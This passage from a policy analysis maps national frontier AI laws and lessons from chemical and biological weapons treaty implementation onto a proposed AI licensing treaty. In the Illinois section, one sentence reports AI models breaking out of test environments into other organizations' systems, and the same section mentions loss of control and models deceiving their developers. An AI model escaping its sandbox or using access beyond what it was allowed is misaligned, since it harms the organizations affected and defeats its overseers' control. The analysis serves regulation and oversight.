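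Under the last wording, Arden and Maren could both charge Voss for the same work. If one state in that position asks, the Anti-Bribery Convention requires them to consult about which should prosecute. An AI treaty needs the same rule, and a duty to share evidence. Arden could not prove that the run was illegal without logs from the other two sites, because its own records would show only 6 × 10²³ FLOP.

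## Fitting the duties onto existing national AI laws

A government that ratified a treaty with these duties would have to fit them into its existing AI law. Most frontier developers operate under the laws of the European Union, the United States or China, and Britain runs the best-known government testing institute.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) comes closest to a declaration duty. Article 51 presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" once its training has used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold or learning that it will. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines call for developers to estimate total training compute before the main training run starts, so notification can come before that run.

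Article 55 requires developers of these models to test them, reduce their risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents without undue delay. A 2025 code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply, gives them 2 to 15 days to report, depending on the harm.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model with access to its source code, and require a developer to restrict or withdraw it. It can also fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers do not need its permission to train a model. The Act bans some practices, such as social scoring, but it does not limit the size of training runs or create criminal offenses.

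### California, New York and Illinois

Three US states have passed frontier AI laws with nearly identical scope. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), all three cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP and impose their heavier duties only on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and the first parts of the Illinois law, SB 315, take effect on 1 January 2027.

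Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and every frontier developer must publish a report when it releases a model. Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days in California and within 72 hours in the other two states, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. In California, these reports go to the Office of Emergency Services, which also accepts reports from the public, according to the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom (2025). In New York, they go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services.

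Illinois has the closest thing to a license. Under the engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a version from before final passage, no large developer may "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. But the statement lists only the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, and no official decides whether to accept it. The penalty for developing without one is $1,000 a day. For a company of Larkfield's size, which uses about $1 million worth of computing a day, that would add roughly 0.1 percent to its computing costs.

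Illinois was also the first state to require independent audits (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). From 2028, a large developer must hire an auditor every year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. But the developer still chooses the auditor, and the auditor checks whether the developer followed the law and its own framework, so a developer with a weak framework could pass.

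The engrossed Illinois text counts theft of a model's parameters as an incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury", although such theft would be one of the most important events to report under a treaty. The same condition applies to loss of control. Anthropic has reported four cases in which its models got into other organizations' systems from test environments. Illinois would probably not have required a report of these cases unless someone was hurt or the model had deceived its developer in a dangerous way.

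California added two laws on auditors in September 2026. SB 813 gives a state agency until January 2028 to act on the selection and regulation of independent verification organizations, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). AB 1405 sets up a state registry of AI auditors, CIO Dive reported. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* calls the SB 813 framework voluntary. Neither law requires developers to hire an auditor or verification organization, but a licensing authority could use the registry.

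### Washington: pending bills and a voluntary accord

Congress has passed no comprehensive AI statute. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reported that, as of 2 December, states were still acting without one.

The US government once came close to imposing a declaration duty. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 told the Commerce Department to make companies report training runs above 10²⁶ operations and the location and capacity of clusters above 10²⁰ operations per second, or about 100,000 H100s. In September 2024 the department proposed quarterly reports that would also cover plans for the next six months. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the department finalized the rule. The text is still a useful model for an American drafter, and the revocation is a reason to put the duty in a statute.

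The leading bill is the FRONTIER Act, which a Republican and a Democrat introduced in July 2026. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, large developers would register with the Commerce Department, undergo annual audits and report incidents. The largest would also need ongoing checks by a verification organization that the department licenses, but developers themselves would not need a license. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding an imminent catastrophic risk, and willfully violating the suspension order would be a crime.

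That power is closer to a treaty-ordered pause than anything now in force, but it would be a poor match. A provisional order expires after 45 days and a final one after 90, and the bill gives federal officials no other way to restrict a model on such grounds. If a treaty secretariat ordered a pause because of imminent danger, the US government could comply beyond those limits only by making fresh findings of its own.

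*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan may go ahead with the bill without her Republican co-author and add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build their successors. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, with a Republican president.

Two other proposals come closer to a prohibition. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would bar the release of superintelligence and pause advanced development until a federal safety agency exists. Representative Ro Khanna reportedly plans a bill with criminal penalties for company employees who deploy unauthorized systems or disable safeguards. As described, the penalties for unauthorized systems begin at deployment, so they might not cover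 an employee who trained such a system and kept it in-house.

Anthropic and OpenAI have asked for rules weaker than licensing. Anthropic's draft bill leaves the burden of proof with the government, and the shared limits OpenAI proposes give governments no role.

The existing federal measures are voluntary. They include the review before release that President Trump ordered in June and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which he signed on 29 September with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord calls for four layers of checks on frontier models: internal controls, an internal team that tests them, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee that receives the reports.

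Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, by a former official of the committee that reviews foreign investment in American companies, applies that committee's legal test to the accord. The test requires the committee's agreements with companies to be effective, verifiable and enforceable. The accord says the companies "believe" that each of them "should" adopt the four layers, so nobody could ever show that a company had broken that commitment. The only firm promise is to meet regularly to set standards.

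Even with stronger verbs, the accord would not fulfil a treaty duty. It does not bind any developer outside the six companies, provides no reports that officials could pass on to an international body, and carries no penalty. The auditors report to the company's own board. An American negotiator might still cite it as compliance if the treaty only required "appropriate measures", the phrase the Miotti draft uses for enforcement. The wording "each Party shall require by law" would prevent this.

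### China and Britain

China regulates public AI services through ministry rules. Under the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services (2023), a service that can influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Officials test the service before they list it, so filing works in practice as permission to launch. The regulator counted 302 filed services at the end of 2024. An app that only calls a model already on the list needs a simpler registration with a local office.

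The assessment is mostly about content and does not consider computation. The technical standard behind it requires a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and covers matters such as political content, discrimination and privacy. The measures also exclude anyone who develops a model without offering it to the public in mainland China, and a treaty would mostly need to cover that kind of development.

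Two other Chinese rules come closer to the treaty's duties. The science ministry's trial measures on ethics review, in force since December 2023, require a second review by outside experts for certain projects, including AI models able to mobilize public opinion. This is the closest any of these jurisdictions comes to approval before development, though the experts consider ethics rather than theft or loss of control. Since November 2025 network operators have also had to report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours.

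Britain has no frontier AI statute. The AI Security Institute tests models with developers' voluntary cooperation. The closest binding power is in the National Security and Investment Act 2021, which lets ministers block the takeover of an AI company on national security grounds.

### Which duties the laws already meet

The table grades each jurisdiction against the six duties a licensing treaty would contain. "Partly" means a binding rule covers some of the duty.

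| Jurisdiction | License | Declaration | Incident report | Audit | Prohibition | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Missing | Partly: notice of large models | Met | Partly: Commission can evaluate | Missing | Partly: fines |
| California | Missing | Missing | Partly: narrow definition | Missing: voluntary scheme | Missing | Partly: civil, to $1 million |
| New York (from 2027) | Partly: registration | Missing | Partly | Missing | Missing | Partly: civil, to $3 million |
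| Illinois (from 2027) | Partly: registration | Missing | Partly: narrow definition | Partly: from 2028 | Missing | Partly: civil, to $3 million |
| US federal | Missing: voluntary review | Missing | Missing | Missing: voluntary accord | Missing | Missing |
| China | Partly: before public launch | Missing | Partly: cyber incidents | Partly: content tests | Missing | Partly: fines, suspension |
| Britain | Missing | Missing | Missing | Missing: voluntary tests | Missing | Missing |

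None of the seven jurisdictions requires a license before training, and their reporting rules are weaker than a drafter might expect. Most collect accident reports and documents published at release. Only the EU requires notice of a model based on its size. None requires a register of chips or bans training runs, whatever their size. The gap between existing law and the treaty duties is widest in the United States, which would be responsible under the treaty for most of the leading developers.

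### Thresholds, releases and exemptions

If Larkfield trained a model with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, it would have to notify the Commission but would fall outside all three state laws. The published drafts set even lower thresholds. The MIRI draft bans training above 10²⁴ FLOP, so every model that the EU and the states regulate by size would be illegal to train. A government that adopted that limit would have to rewrite the scope of its law. If the treaty instead set a monitoring threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, as in Larkfield's first example, the EU threshold would need no change.

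Laws with equal thresholds can still cover different models if they count computation differently. Recital 111 of the EU Act includes the computation used to generate synthetic training data. The Illinois definition includes the original run and later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other modifications, but on a natural reading it excludes data generation. Suppose a developer spends 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP on the first run, 1.5 × 10²⁵ on reinforcement learning and 10²⁵ on generating data. The European total is 1.05 × 10²⁶ and the Illinois total is 9.5 × 10²⁵, just under the state's threshold. The treaty's counting rule should replace both.

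Governments also need to be able to lower the computation threshold. The Commission can amend the EU threshold by a delegated act, which takes effect unless the Parliament or the Council objects within a few months. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the responsible official could only "increase" the threshold. The official could exempt more developers as methods improved but could not lower the threshold if the treaty limit fell.

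Most existing duties apply when a model is released. The EU Act does not cover research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and under Recital 97 a model used only for a company's internal processes may never count as on the market. Larkfield could train a model of 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, twice the banned level in its example, and use it only to design its next model. The state laws go somewhat further and require large developers to assess the risks of internal use. Illinois also requires them to send the state summaries, normally every three months, but officials would still first learn of a model after its training.

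Government laboratories are largely outside these laws. The EU Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, and models built solely for scientific research. The engrossed Illinois text defines a developer as a person and lists only nongovernmental bodies. Both that text and the FRONTIER Act exclude lawful federal activity from what counts as catastrophic risk. These exemptions make sense in consumer and safety law, but a treaty that covers military training runs needs a separate statute binding ministries and armed forces, probably with its own security-cleared inspectors.

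### State laws under a federal treaty

Under international law, the United States is a single party to a treaty. If Illinois failed to collect a report that the treaty required, the United States would be in breach and could not use its constitution as an excuse.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three state laws already form a de facto national standard, because developers will deploy their models in those states and everywhere else. This is convincing for public products, but it fails for a model that a company trains in Texas and never releases, and secret training runs are the ones a treaty most needs to find. Reports would also go to state governments rather than the federal government. Under the engrossed Illinois text, the state "may" pass incident reports to the federal government but has no duty to. Any of the three legislatures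 could also repeal its law without the US Senate's consent.

Congress could replace state regulation of frontier AI with federal law, since large-scale training for a national market is interstate commerce. It would have little need to rely on a treaty for extra power, so the question the Supreme Court avoided in *Bond*, how far a treaty extends federal power, would be unlikely to matter. The obstacle is political. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). That December the president ordered a Justice Department task force to challenge such laws in court. In February 2026 the White House told a Utah senator that it was "categorically opposed" to a frontier AI bill in the state, and the bill then died, according to Broadband Breakfast's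 *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The federal government has therefore been opposing the only binding American rules on frontier developers without replacing them.

A statute implementing the treaty would have to settle how far federal law overrides state AI laws, which is also in dispute over the FRONTIER Act. As introduced, the bill would bar states from imposing new duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. In November Trahan proposed "floor preemption", under which more protective state laws would survive. Matt Schruers, head of a technology trade group, objects that states could adopt different definitions, leaving developers unsure what applies to them. Doug Fiefia, the Utah bill's sponsor, called three years "a lifetime in AI" in response to a separate proposal for a three-year freeze.

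Both men have a point, and a treaty statute can accommodate them by treating definitions and duties differently. Thresholds, counting rules and the form of a declaration should be the same nationwide, because officials have to add up the figures. The statute can set minimum safeguards that individual states may exceed, just as the treaty would let countries exceed its criteria.

An Illinois clause would help with the transition by letting the state's agency designate a federal law with equivalent requirements. A developer that follows the designated law then complies with the state law. To qualify, the federal law must include independent audits. If Congress implemented the treaty without them, developers would have to satisfy both systems.

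Federal countries sometimes ask for a "federal clause", such as Article 41 of the Refugee Convention (1951), which lets a federal government meet its duty on matters within its constituent states' powers by recommending that they act. A licensing treaty should not include one, because a recommendation to Texas would not stop developers there.

### Who joins for Europe

Article 3 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union gives the EU the sole power to conclude international agreements that could affect its common rules. The AI Act sets such rules, and the Commission alone enforces its chapter on general-purpose models. France, for example, could therefore not simply ratify a licensing treaty and set up its own system for models on the European market.

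The EU could not implement the whole treaty alone either. National security remains each member state's responsibility, so the states would regulate military AI training runs and sites. The EU can require its members to criminalize some serious cross-border conduct, but national prosecutors would bring the cases. The treaty would probably be a mixed agreement, which the EU and all 27 member states would each ratify, so one reluctant parliament could delay it for years.

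The Chemical Weapons Convention is open only to states, so copying its membership clause would exclude the EU. The Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer (1985) is a better model. It admits regional organizations and requires them to declare which matters they control, so that other parties know whom to ask about a missing report. It gives an organization as many votes as it has member states in the treaty, and prevents the organization and its members from both voting on the same matter. The AI treaty should also let parties designate a "national or regional authority", because the licensing office in Europe would probably be the Commission's AI Office. That office both promotes and regulates European AI, which would breach the separation that the licensing duty requires unless the EU split the two jobs.

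### From an EU notification to a treaty declaration

Suppose Arden is an EU member and Larkfield plans a training run there of 10²⁶ FLOP on its 20,000 H100s. The board approves the plan on 1 March 2029, and training starts on 1 June. At half the chips' peak speed, the run will take about 117 days. The treaty requires a declaration 30 days before the start, on 2 May.

If Larkfield knows on 1 March that it will exceed 10²⁵ FLOP, its EU notification is due by 15 March, well before training starts. If it claims that its plans were uncertain until the run passed 10²⁵, the deadline moves to about 26 June, because the run would take nearly 12 days to reach that threshold and Larkfield would then have two weeks to notify. By then the run would be more than a fifth complete. The Commission's guidelines support the earlier date, but they do not bind a court.

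Article 52 requires only enough information to show that the model meets the condition. The table compares that minimum with the declaration form from the Osmund example.

| Treaty field | In the minimum EU notification? | Where else EU officials could find it |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Yes | |
| Estimated total | Yes | |
| License number | No | No license exists |
| Site, and type and number of chips | No | Energy report gives the site and its power, not the chips |
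| Cloud provider | No | Request to the developer |
| Start and end dates | No | Technical documentation gives the training time |
| Number format | No | Request to the developer |
| Model size, techniques, description of data | No | Technical documentation |
| Code | No | Commission evaluation |
| Earlier and planned further training | No | Request to the developer |
| Actual total | No | Technical documentation |

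A separate law requires the energy report. Since 2024, EU data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment have had to report their location and energy consumption to a European database every year, unless they serve only defense or civil protection. Larkfield's chips alone draw 14 megawatts, well above that threshold. The database could become the start of a chip register if the EU added chip types and quantities, though it would miss a cluster of a few hundred chips.

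The technical documentation fills several gaps, but the Commission gets it only on request, and the duty to keep it concerns models on the market. The Commission can add items to its contents by delegated act. Moving the site, chips and dates into the notification itself would take an amendment to the Act, perhaps in these words:

"A notification under this Article shall reach the Commission at least 45 days before training begins. It shall state the site and its operator, the type and number of chips, the number format, and the planned dates and total computation of the training run."

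The Commission would then have 15 days to check the figures and forward them. It would also need the legal right to forward them. Article 78 of the Act keeps developers' submissions confidential and allows the Commission to share them with regulators in other countries under a confidentiality agreement. It does not mention international organizations, so the amendment should name the treaty's secretariat as a permitted recipient.

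## Getting states to pass and apply the laws: lessons from the chemical and biological weapons conventions

Amending a statute, as in the EU example, is quick in theory, but parliaments often take a long time to do it. The best evidence of how long comes from the Chemical Weapons Convention, because the OPCW, which administers it, has counted its members' implementing laws since 2003.

### Parties with laws and parties without

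By 31 July 2025, 192 of the 193 parties, all but Somalia, had a national authority, according to the OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025). The OPCW also looks for seven "initial measures", the minimum for a state without chemical weapons or declarable plants: definitions, controls on listed chemicals, prohibitions, penalties, application to nationals abroad, a legal basis for regulations, and the national authority itself. Only 130 parties (67 percent) had all seven, while 36 had some and 27 had reported no legislation.

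States have more often made violations a crime than given inspectors the legal powers they need. While 150 parties reported full penalties for breaking the basic ban, only 118 had fully provided for inspectors to enter facilities.

These figures are based on governments' own reports. When a state doesn't answer, the OPCW generally leaves its status unchanged. At least four of the 130 (Kiribati, Niue, the Comoros and Lesotho) last updated their entries between 2010 and 2012, before the parties agreed on the seven measures in 2013. Of the 27 states without laws, only nine replied to the 2025 request for information.

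Progress is also slow. In 2013, 107 parties had complete laws. OPCW (2021) counted 118, and the total reached 128 in 2024 and 130 in 2025. At the average rate since 2013, about two a year, the remaining 63 parties would need about three decades.

States update their laws even more slowly than they pass them. The Chemical Weapons Convention's new controls on nerve agents took effect in June 2020. Five years later, 82 parties had brought them into national law or had needed no change, 12 were working on it, and the other 99 had either done nothing or not told the OPCW. An AI treaty would need much more frequent updates. If its training limit fell each year to a third of its previous level, after five years a state whose statute still contained the original figure would allow training runs 243 times larger than the treaty did.

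### The 2003 action plan

Six years after the Chemical Weapons Convention entered into force, only a third of its parties had laws covering all the areas the OPCW then considered essential. A review conference in May 2003 called for an action plan (Spence 2005, *Achieving Effective Action on Universality and National Implementation*), and the parties adopted one that October.

OPCW's *Plan of Action Regarding the Implementation of Article VII Obligations* (2003) gave every state until November 2005 to name a national authority, pass implementing laws and submit the texts. States that needed help were to ask for it by March 2004. The parties also promised to consider "any appropriate measures" in 2005 to ensure compliance, but did not specify them.

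When the deadline passed, a "sizeable number" of states had still not met it, according to OPCW's *Follow-up to the Plan of Action Regarding the Implementation of Article VII* (2005). The parties set new dates in 2006 and told the Executive Council to consult states that sent no information. They also told the secretariat to focus its technical help for the least responsive states on setting up a national authority and drafting laws. No state lost any rights, and in 2007 the parties repeated their call for implementation (OPCW, 2007).

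| Year | Parties | With a national authority | With laws covering all key areas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 154 | 126 (82%) | 51 (33%) |
| 2006 | 181 | 172 (95%) | 72 (40%) |
| 2008 | 184 | 177 (96%) | 82 (45%) |
| 2009 | 188 | 181 (96%) | 86 (46%) |

The figures come from OPCW's *Report to the Conference of the States Parties at Its Fourteenth Session* (2009), which uses older criteria than the 2025 count. States set up national authorities quickly because a minister can usually name one by letter, whereas penal laws need a parliament. Another 35 states passed complete laws in the six years under the plan, compared with 51 in the six years before it. The slower pace does not prove that the plan failed, because the remaining states were probably harder cases and new members kept joining without laws. But it suggests that a deadline adds little when states face no consequence for missing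 it.

### The biological convention: a duty without a checker

The Biological Weapons Convention (1972) has nearly 190 parties. Article IV requires each party to take "any necessary measures to prohibit and prevent" the making and keeping of biological weapons on its territory or anywhere under its control. The article does not mention crimes, penalties, a national office or reports.

Governments negotiated for six years over a body to verify compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention, until the United States rejected the draft in 2001. A support unit in Geneva, now with four staff, collects yearly reports on subjects such as laboratories and legislation. Somewhat more than half of the parties have filed them in recent years, and nobody has the right to check them. There is no official count of laws comparable to the OPCW's 130 for the chemical convention.

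The parties to both conventions took up national laws in autumn 2003. The chemical parties set a deadline for passing them, while the biological parties agreed only "on the value of" reviewing their laws and updating them where necessary. Spence proposed that the biological parties copy the chemical plan at their 2006 conference. The conference created a support unit but set no deadline.

According to CBW Events, which reports on the talks, routine visits give a state a reason to keep its declarations accurate, and without them it has less incentive to implement the treaty rigorously at home. Governments have been working on ways to strengthen the Biological Weapons Convention since 2023. *Operationalizing Article VII of the Biological Weapons Convention*, from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, describes draft recommendations that negotiators provisionally adopted in 2026, but these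 concern a different article, which covers help for states exposed to danger by a violation.

Leaving the details to each state produced long delays even in capable countries. The United States ratified the biological convention in 1975 but did not make private possession of biological weapons a federal crime until 1990.

### The United States and the chemical convention, 1997–2000

The US Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention on 24 April 1997 by 74 votes to 26, with 28 conditions. The United States ratified it the next day, four days before it entered into force. The government declared its military stockpile on time in May. But no statute required chemical companies to report their figures, so the government could not declare the country's chemical industry, then the largest in the world.

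Congress took 18 months after the United States ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention to pass a law implementing it. An early version was part of a bill imposing sanctions over missile technology for Iran, which President Clinton vetoed in June 1998 because of the sanctions. The Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act passed that October as part of a large spending law. The Commerce Department issued its regulations at the end of 1999, and the US industry declaration reached The Hague in spring 2000, about three years late. Meanwhile, inspectors visited plants in other countries, and some of those countries' governments complained that American companies were escaping inspection.

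The act also limits inspections in ways the convention does not allow for. The president may refuse any inspection that might threaten national security. Samples may not leave the country for analysis, although the convention lets inspectors send them to approved laboratories abroad. If a company refuses entry, officials must obtain a warrant. No party had requested a challenge inspection by 2025, so nobody has tested the president's power to refuse one. The provision nevertheless gave other governments an excuse to claim the same power.

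The OPCW still lists the United States among the 130 states with complete laws. Its count records whether a law contains the seven measures, but not whether it also contains clauses that remove part of a duty.

Nothing suggests that the American delay hid a violation, but the same delay could matter much more with AI. In three years, Larkfield's 20,000 chips, running at half speed, could perform about 1.9 × 10²⁷ operations before its government filed any declaration. That is enough for some 1,900 training runs at the MIRI draft's limit.

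### Japan and sarin

Japan's experience shows the harm that can follow when a state has no criminal law against chemical weapons. Aum Shinrikyo, a religious sect, released the nerve agent sarin in the city of Matsumoto in June 1994, killing eight people, and on the Tokyo subway on 20 March 1995, killing more than a dozen and injuring thousands.

Japan had signed the chemical convention in 1993 but not ratified it, and no Japanese law prohibited making sarin. The sect bought its ingredients through front companies and built a plant near Mount Fuji. In late 1994 police scientists found traces of a sarin by-product in soil near the sect's compound, and a newspaper reported the finding on New Year's Day. Because making sarin was not an offense, investigators had to connect the sect with another crime. They planned to raid it on 22 March over a kidnapping, but the sect attacked two days before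 the planned raid.

A ban on production would have given the police grounds to search the plant once they had the soil samples, though it might not have prevented the subway attack. The police were also wary of moving against a registered religion, and after Matsumoto they had spent months suspecting an innocent resident. Within five weeks of the subway attack, Japan enacted two laws, one on chemical weapons generally and one on sarin and similar substances. It ratified the convention that September.

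Police who learned of a secret training run today would be in a similar position. None of the seven jurisdictions compared earlier makes a training run a crime because of its size, so investigators would have to rely on another offense, such as smuggling chips or stealing a model.

### Why states fall behind, and what would recur with AI

Small administrations account for many of the gaps. The OPCW lists frequent staff turnover, lost records and a lack of people able to draft the laws, and some national authorities do not learn what other ministries have enacted. This would matter less at first with AI, because most small states have no frontier developer and few chips.

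Many of the same states have no chemical industry to regulate. This is a poor reason not to pass chemical weapons laws, since Aum Shinrikyo needed only ordinary equipment and a few trained people to make sarin. States without large AI clusters have a better reason not to pass AI laws for now, because a cluster too small to require registration would take years to reach the MIRI draft's limit on training compute. That reason will weaken as training methods improve and the treaty's limits fall.

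Governments delay laws they consider low priority, even where officials are competent. Spence, drawing on an OPCW paper about states that had not joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, mentions African governments that had more pressing problems with AIDS, drought and debt. Elections also replace ministers whom officials had persuaded. Most governments would give an AI treaty similarly low priority. AI is a high priority in the United States and China, so delay there would come from companies and ministries that oppose parts of the law.

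Congress would almost certainly be slow to implement an AI treaty too. The American chemical industry supported the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, but Congress still took 18 months to pass the implementing law, partly because of an unrelated dispute over Iran. Frontier AI developers are more divided, so Congress would probably take longer to pass an AI statute.

Deliberate reservation is the most serious of these causes for an AI treaty. Legislators who distrust foreign inspectors could copy, almost word for word, the provision in the 1998 act that lets the president refuse inspections. A government can also pass good laws and ignore them, which a count of statutes would not reveal. The Soviet Union ratified the biological convention in 1975 and then ran a large secret weapons program, which President Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992.

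The Chemical Weapons Convention's record misleads drafters of an AI treaty if they look only at how many states have passed laws, because the states that have done the least to implement it mostly have little to declare. Scher and colleagues describe the United States and China as the centers of most frontier AI development, so two legislatures would decide most of the outcome. If 99 of 100 parties passed their laws and the other held 70 percent of the chips, implementation would be 99 percent by state and 30 percent by computing capacity. An AI secretariat should publish both figures.

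### States that newly host data centers

A country with no AI developer of its own can attract AI chips with cheap power, land and state money. In 2025, OpenAI and its partners announced a one-gigawatt project in Abu Dhabi, with a first stage of 200 megawatts. If each H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its server and cooling, 200 megawatts would run roughly 140,000 of them. At half speed, they would perform 10²⁴ FLOP in about two hours.

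Companies can build AI data centers much faster than some states pass the laws a treaty requires. In 2024 xAI installed 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips in Memphis in 122 days. Angola and Myanmar joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2015 and had only part of the required laws ten years later.

According to the OPCW, some likely hosts, including the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Malaysia, have complete laws implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention. Iceland, which has cheap electricity and an established data center industry, has only some of the required measures, as do Bahrain and Kuwait. Kenya has been a party since 1997 and still has only a draft law. These records are weak evidence of how well any of these states would regulate AI, but they show which governments have been slow to meet a similar duty.

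A host state may also know little about the developers using data centres on its territory. CBW Events notes that past smuggling networks used companies whose governments did not know what the companies were doing. A foreign cloud provider could rent a whole site to a developer registered in a third country, and a ministry with two officials would have nobody able to interpret the logs.

The treaty could close this gap by forbidding parties to let their companies build, supply or operate a cluster above a set size in another party's territory until that state's law allowed it to license training runs and admit inspectors. The company's home state would enforce the rule, so enforcement would not depend on the state with the weakest administration. Examiners from the secretariat or a neighboring regulator could work under the host's authority until it had trained its own staff.

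### Remedies and their record

Model laws are easy to produce, and they work when a government already wants the result. More than 80 countries have based arbitration statutes on a United Nations model from 1985. The OPCW has offered sample clauses since at least 2010, yet 27 of its members still report having no law. In 2025, 25 of those 27 had a draft under development or consideration. Most of them have a text, but their parliaments are unwilling to vote on it. A model law for AI would mainly help keep definitions and counting rules identical across countries.

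Technical help has done more. In 2009 the OPCW judged visits by its own staff the most effective form of help, because the visits also trained officials and helped set up the national authority. It warned that without regular contact, processes could easily "have to be started from scratch". In 2025 the Gambia, Niger and Somalia had dropped their earlier drafts and were starting again. The OPCW now also invites decision makers, and in July 2025 three parliamentarians from the Marshall Islands came to The Hague to work through their bill. Such help suits small countries that host data centers, but it would not change votes in the US Senate.

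The UN Security Council can require every state to pass laws. Resolution 1540, which it adopted by consensus in April 2004 (SIPRI's *Chemical and biological warfare* (2005)), requires all UN members to have laws keeping nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from private groups and asks them to report. The resolution applies even to states outside the treaties, but the Council has never punished a state for failing to pass the required laws. Either the United States or China could veto a similar resolution on AI.

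Peer review works better when the reviewers publish unwelcome findings and review the same country repeatedly. Under the OECD's Anti-Bribery Convention, other members examine each party's law and then how prosecutors use it. Britain ratified in 1998 and relied on its old statutes. After years of public criticism from the reviewers, Parliament passed the Bribery Act in 2010. By contrast, the nuclear safety reviews of Japan ended without a public verdict that its government had to answer.

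Suspending voting rights has a mixed record. The parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention took away Syria's vote in April 2021 over chemical attacks and its failure to give a full account of its weapons. The Assad government did not comply before it fell in December 2024. The OPCW restored the vote in July 2026, after Syria had opened sites to inspectors, AP (2026) reported. The Syrian Network for Human Rights argues that Syria had still not fully met the condition set in 2021. The OPCW has never suspended a state merely for lacking the laws the convention requires.

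Suspending a state's trade seems to hurt it more than suspending its vote. In 2002 a committee of CITES, the treaty on trade in endangered species, recommended that the treaty's members suspend wildlife trade with Fiji, which had no adequate law to implement the treaty. Fiji passed one that year. For a state that imports all its AI chips, the equivalent would be a pause in deliveries. This would have much less effect on the United States, whose companies design most AI chips.

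The strongest remedy is to require states to pass the laws before they join. VERTIC, a London organization that helps draft such laws, explains in *National Implementation Measures* that a state's duties under the chemical convention begin when the treaty binds it, and that it passes its laws afterward. Some states chose to put their laws in place first. Britain passed its act a month before it ratified in 1996. China issued regulations on controlled chemicals in December 1995 and ratified in April 1997.

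Legislating first has a cost. Had the rule applied to Washington, the United States could not have joined before October 1998, and until then it would have owed nothing. In an AI treaty, the same rule could leave the main developers outside for years. A clause could reduce the damage by adding an interim duty:

"This Treaty shall enter into force for a State once the Secretariat has received the State's laws under Articles 2 to 6 and a first set of declarations collected under those laws. From signature until that date, the State shall notify the other signatories of every training run it knows of above the monitoring threshold."

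The first declarations are required because they show that the office works as well as that the statute exists. The words "of which it knows" are a concession to governments without a statute, which cannot compel their companies to give them information. The secretariat should only check that the listed items are present, because few parliaments would accept the clause if it could reject a law as inadequate.

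### A checklist for telling laws from implementation

The OPCW already tests practice in one way, by tracking each year which states have filed their declarations on time, as in its *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026). The table extends this to an AI treaty. A state with no developers cannot show refused licenses or prosecutions, so it should pass those rows by running an exercise in which its officials handle an invented case. Under the table's tests, the United States in early 1999 would have shown a criminal law on chemical weapons and a power of inspection, but no industry declarations or inspected plants.

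| Subject | The state has only legislated if | The state has implemented if |
|---|---|---|
| National authority | A decree names an office | The office has a budget, technical staff and a record of decisions |
| License | The statute requires one | Officials have refused, amended or attached conditions to an application, with written reasons |
| Run declarations | Companies must report | Reports arrive on time and match cloud providers' records |
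| Chip register | The statute orders one | Its totals agree with sales and transfer notices |
| Thresholds | The statute prints the original figure | The treaty's current figure is in force |
| Offenses | The penal code contains them | Named investigators can obtain logs and have opened a case or run an exercise |
| Conduct abroad | The law covers nationals and companies overseas | Prosecutors have exchanged evidence with another party |
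| Inspections | The law admits inspectors | Inspectors have visited, and no clause lets the government refuse them |
| Secrets | The law punishes leaks | The authority logs access, and an outsider has tested its security |
| Government sites | The law exempts them or does not mention them | Military and intelligence sites appear in the declarations |
| Foreign-owned data centers | General business law applies | The authority knows the operator and main customers, and has inspected the site |

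## Winning industry's acceptance

Companies can help governments pass the laws that implement a treaty, or they can delay or weaken those laws. Chemical manufacturers helped write the inspection rules of the Chemical Weapons Convention and lobbied the US Senate to accept them. The American drug industry, however, fought an inspection protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention, and the US government rejected it in 2001.

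### Chemical manufacturers and the chemical convention

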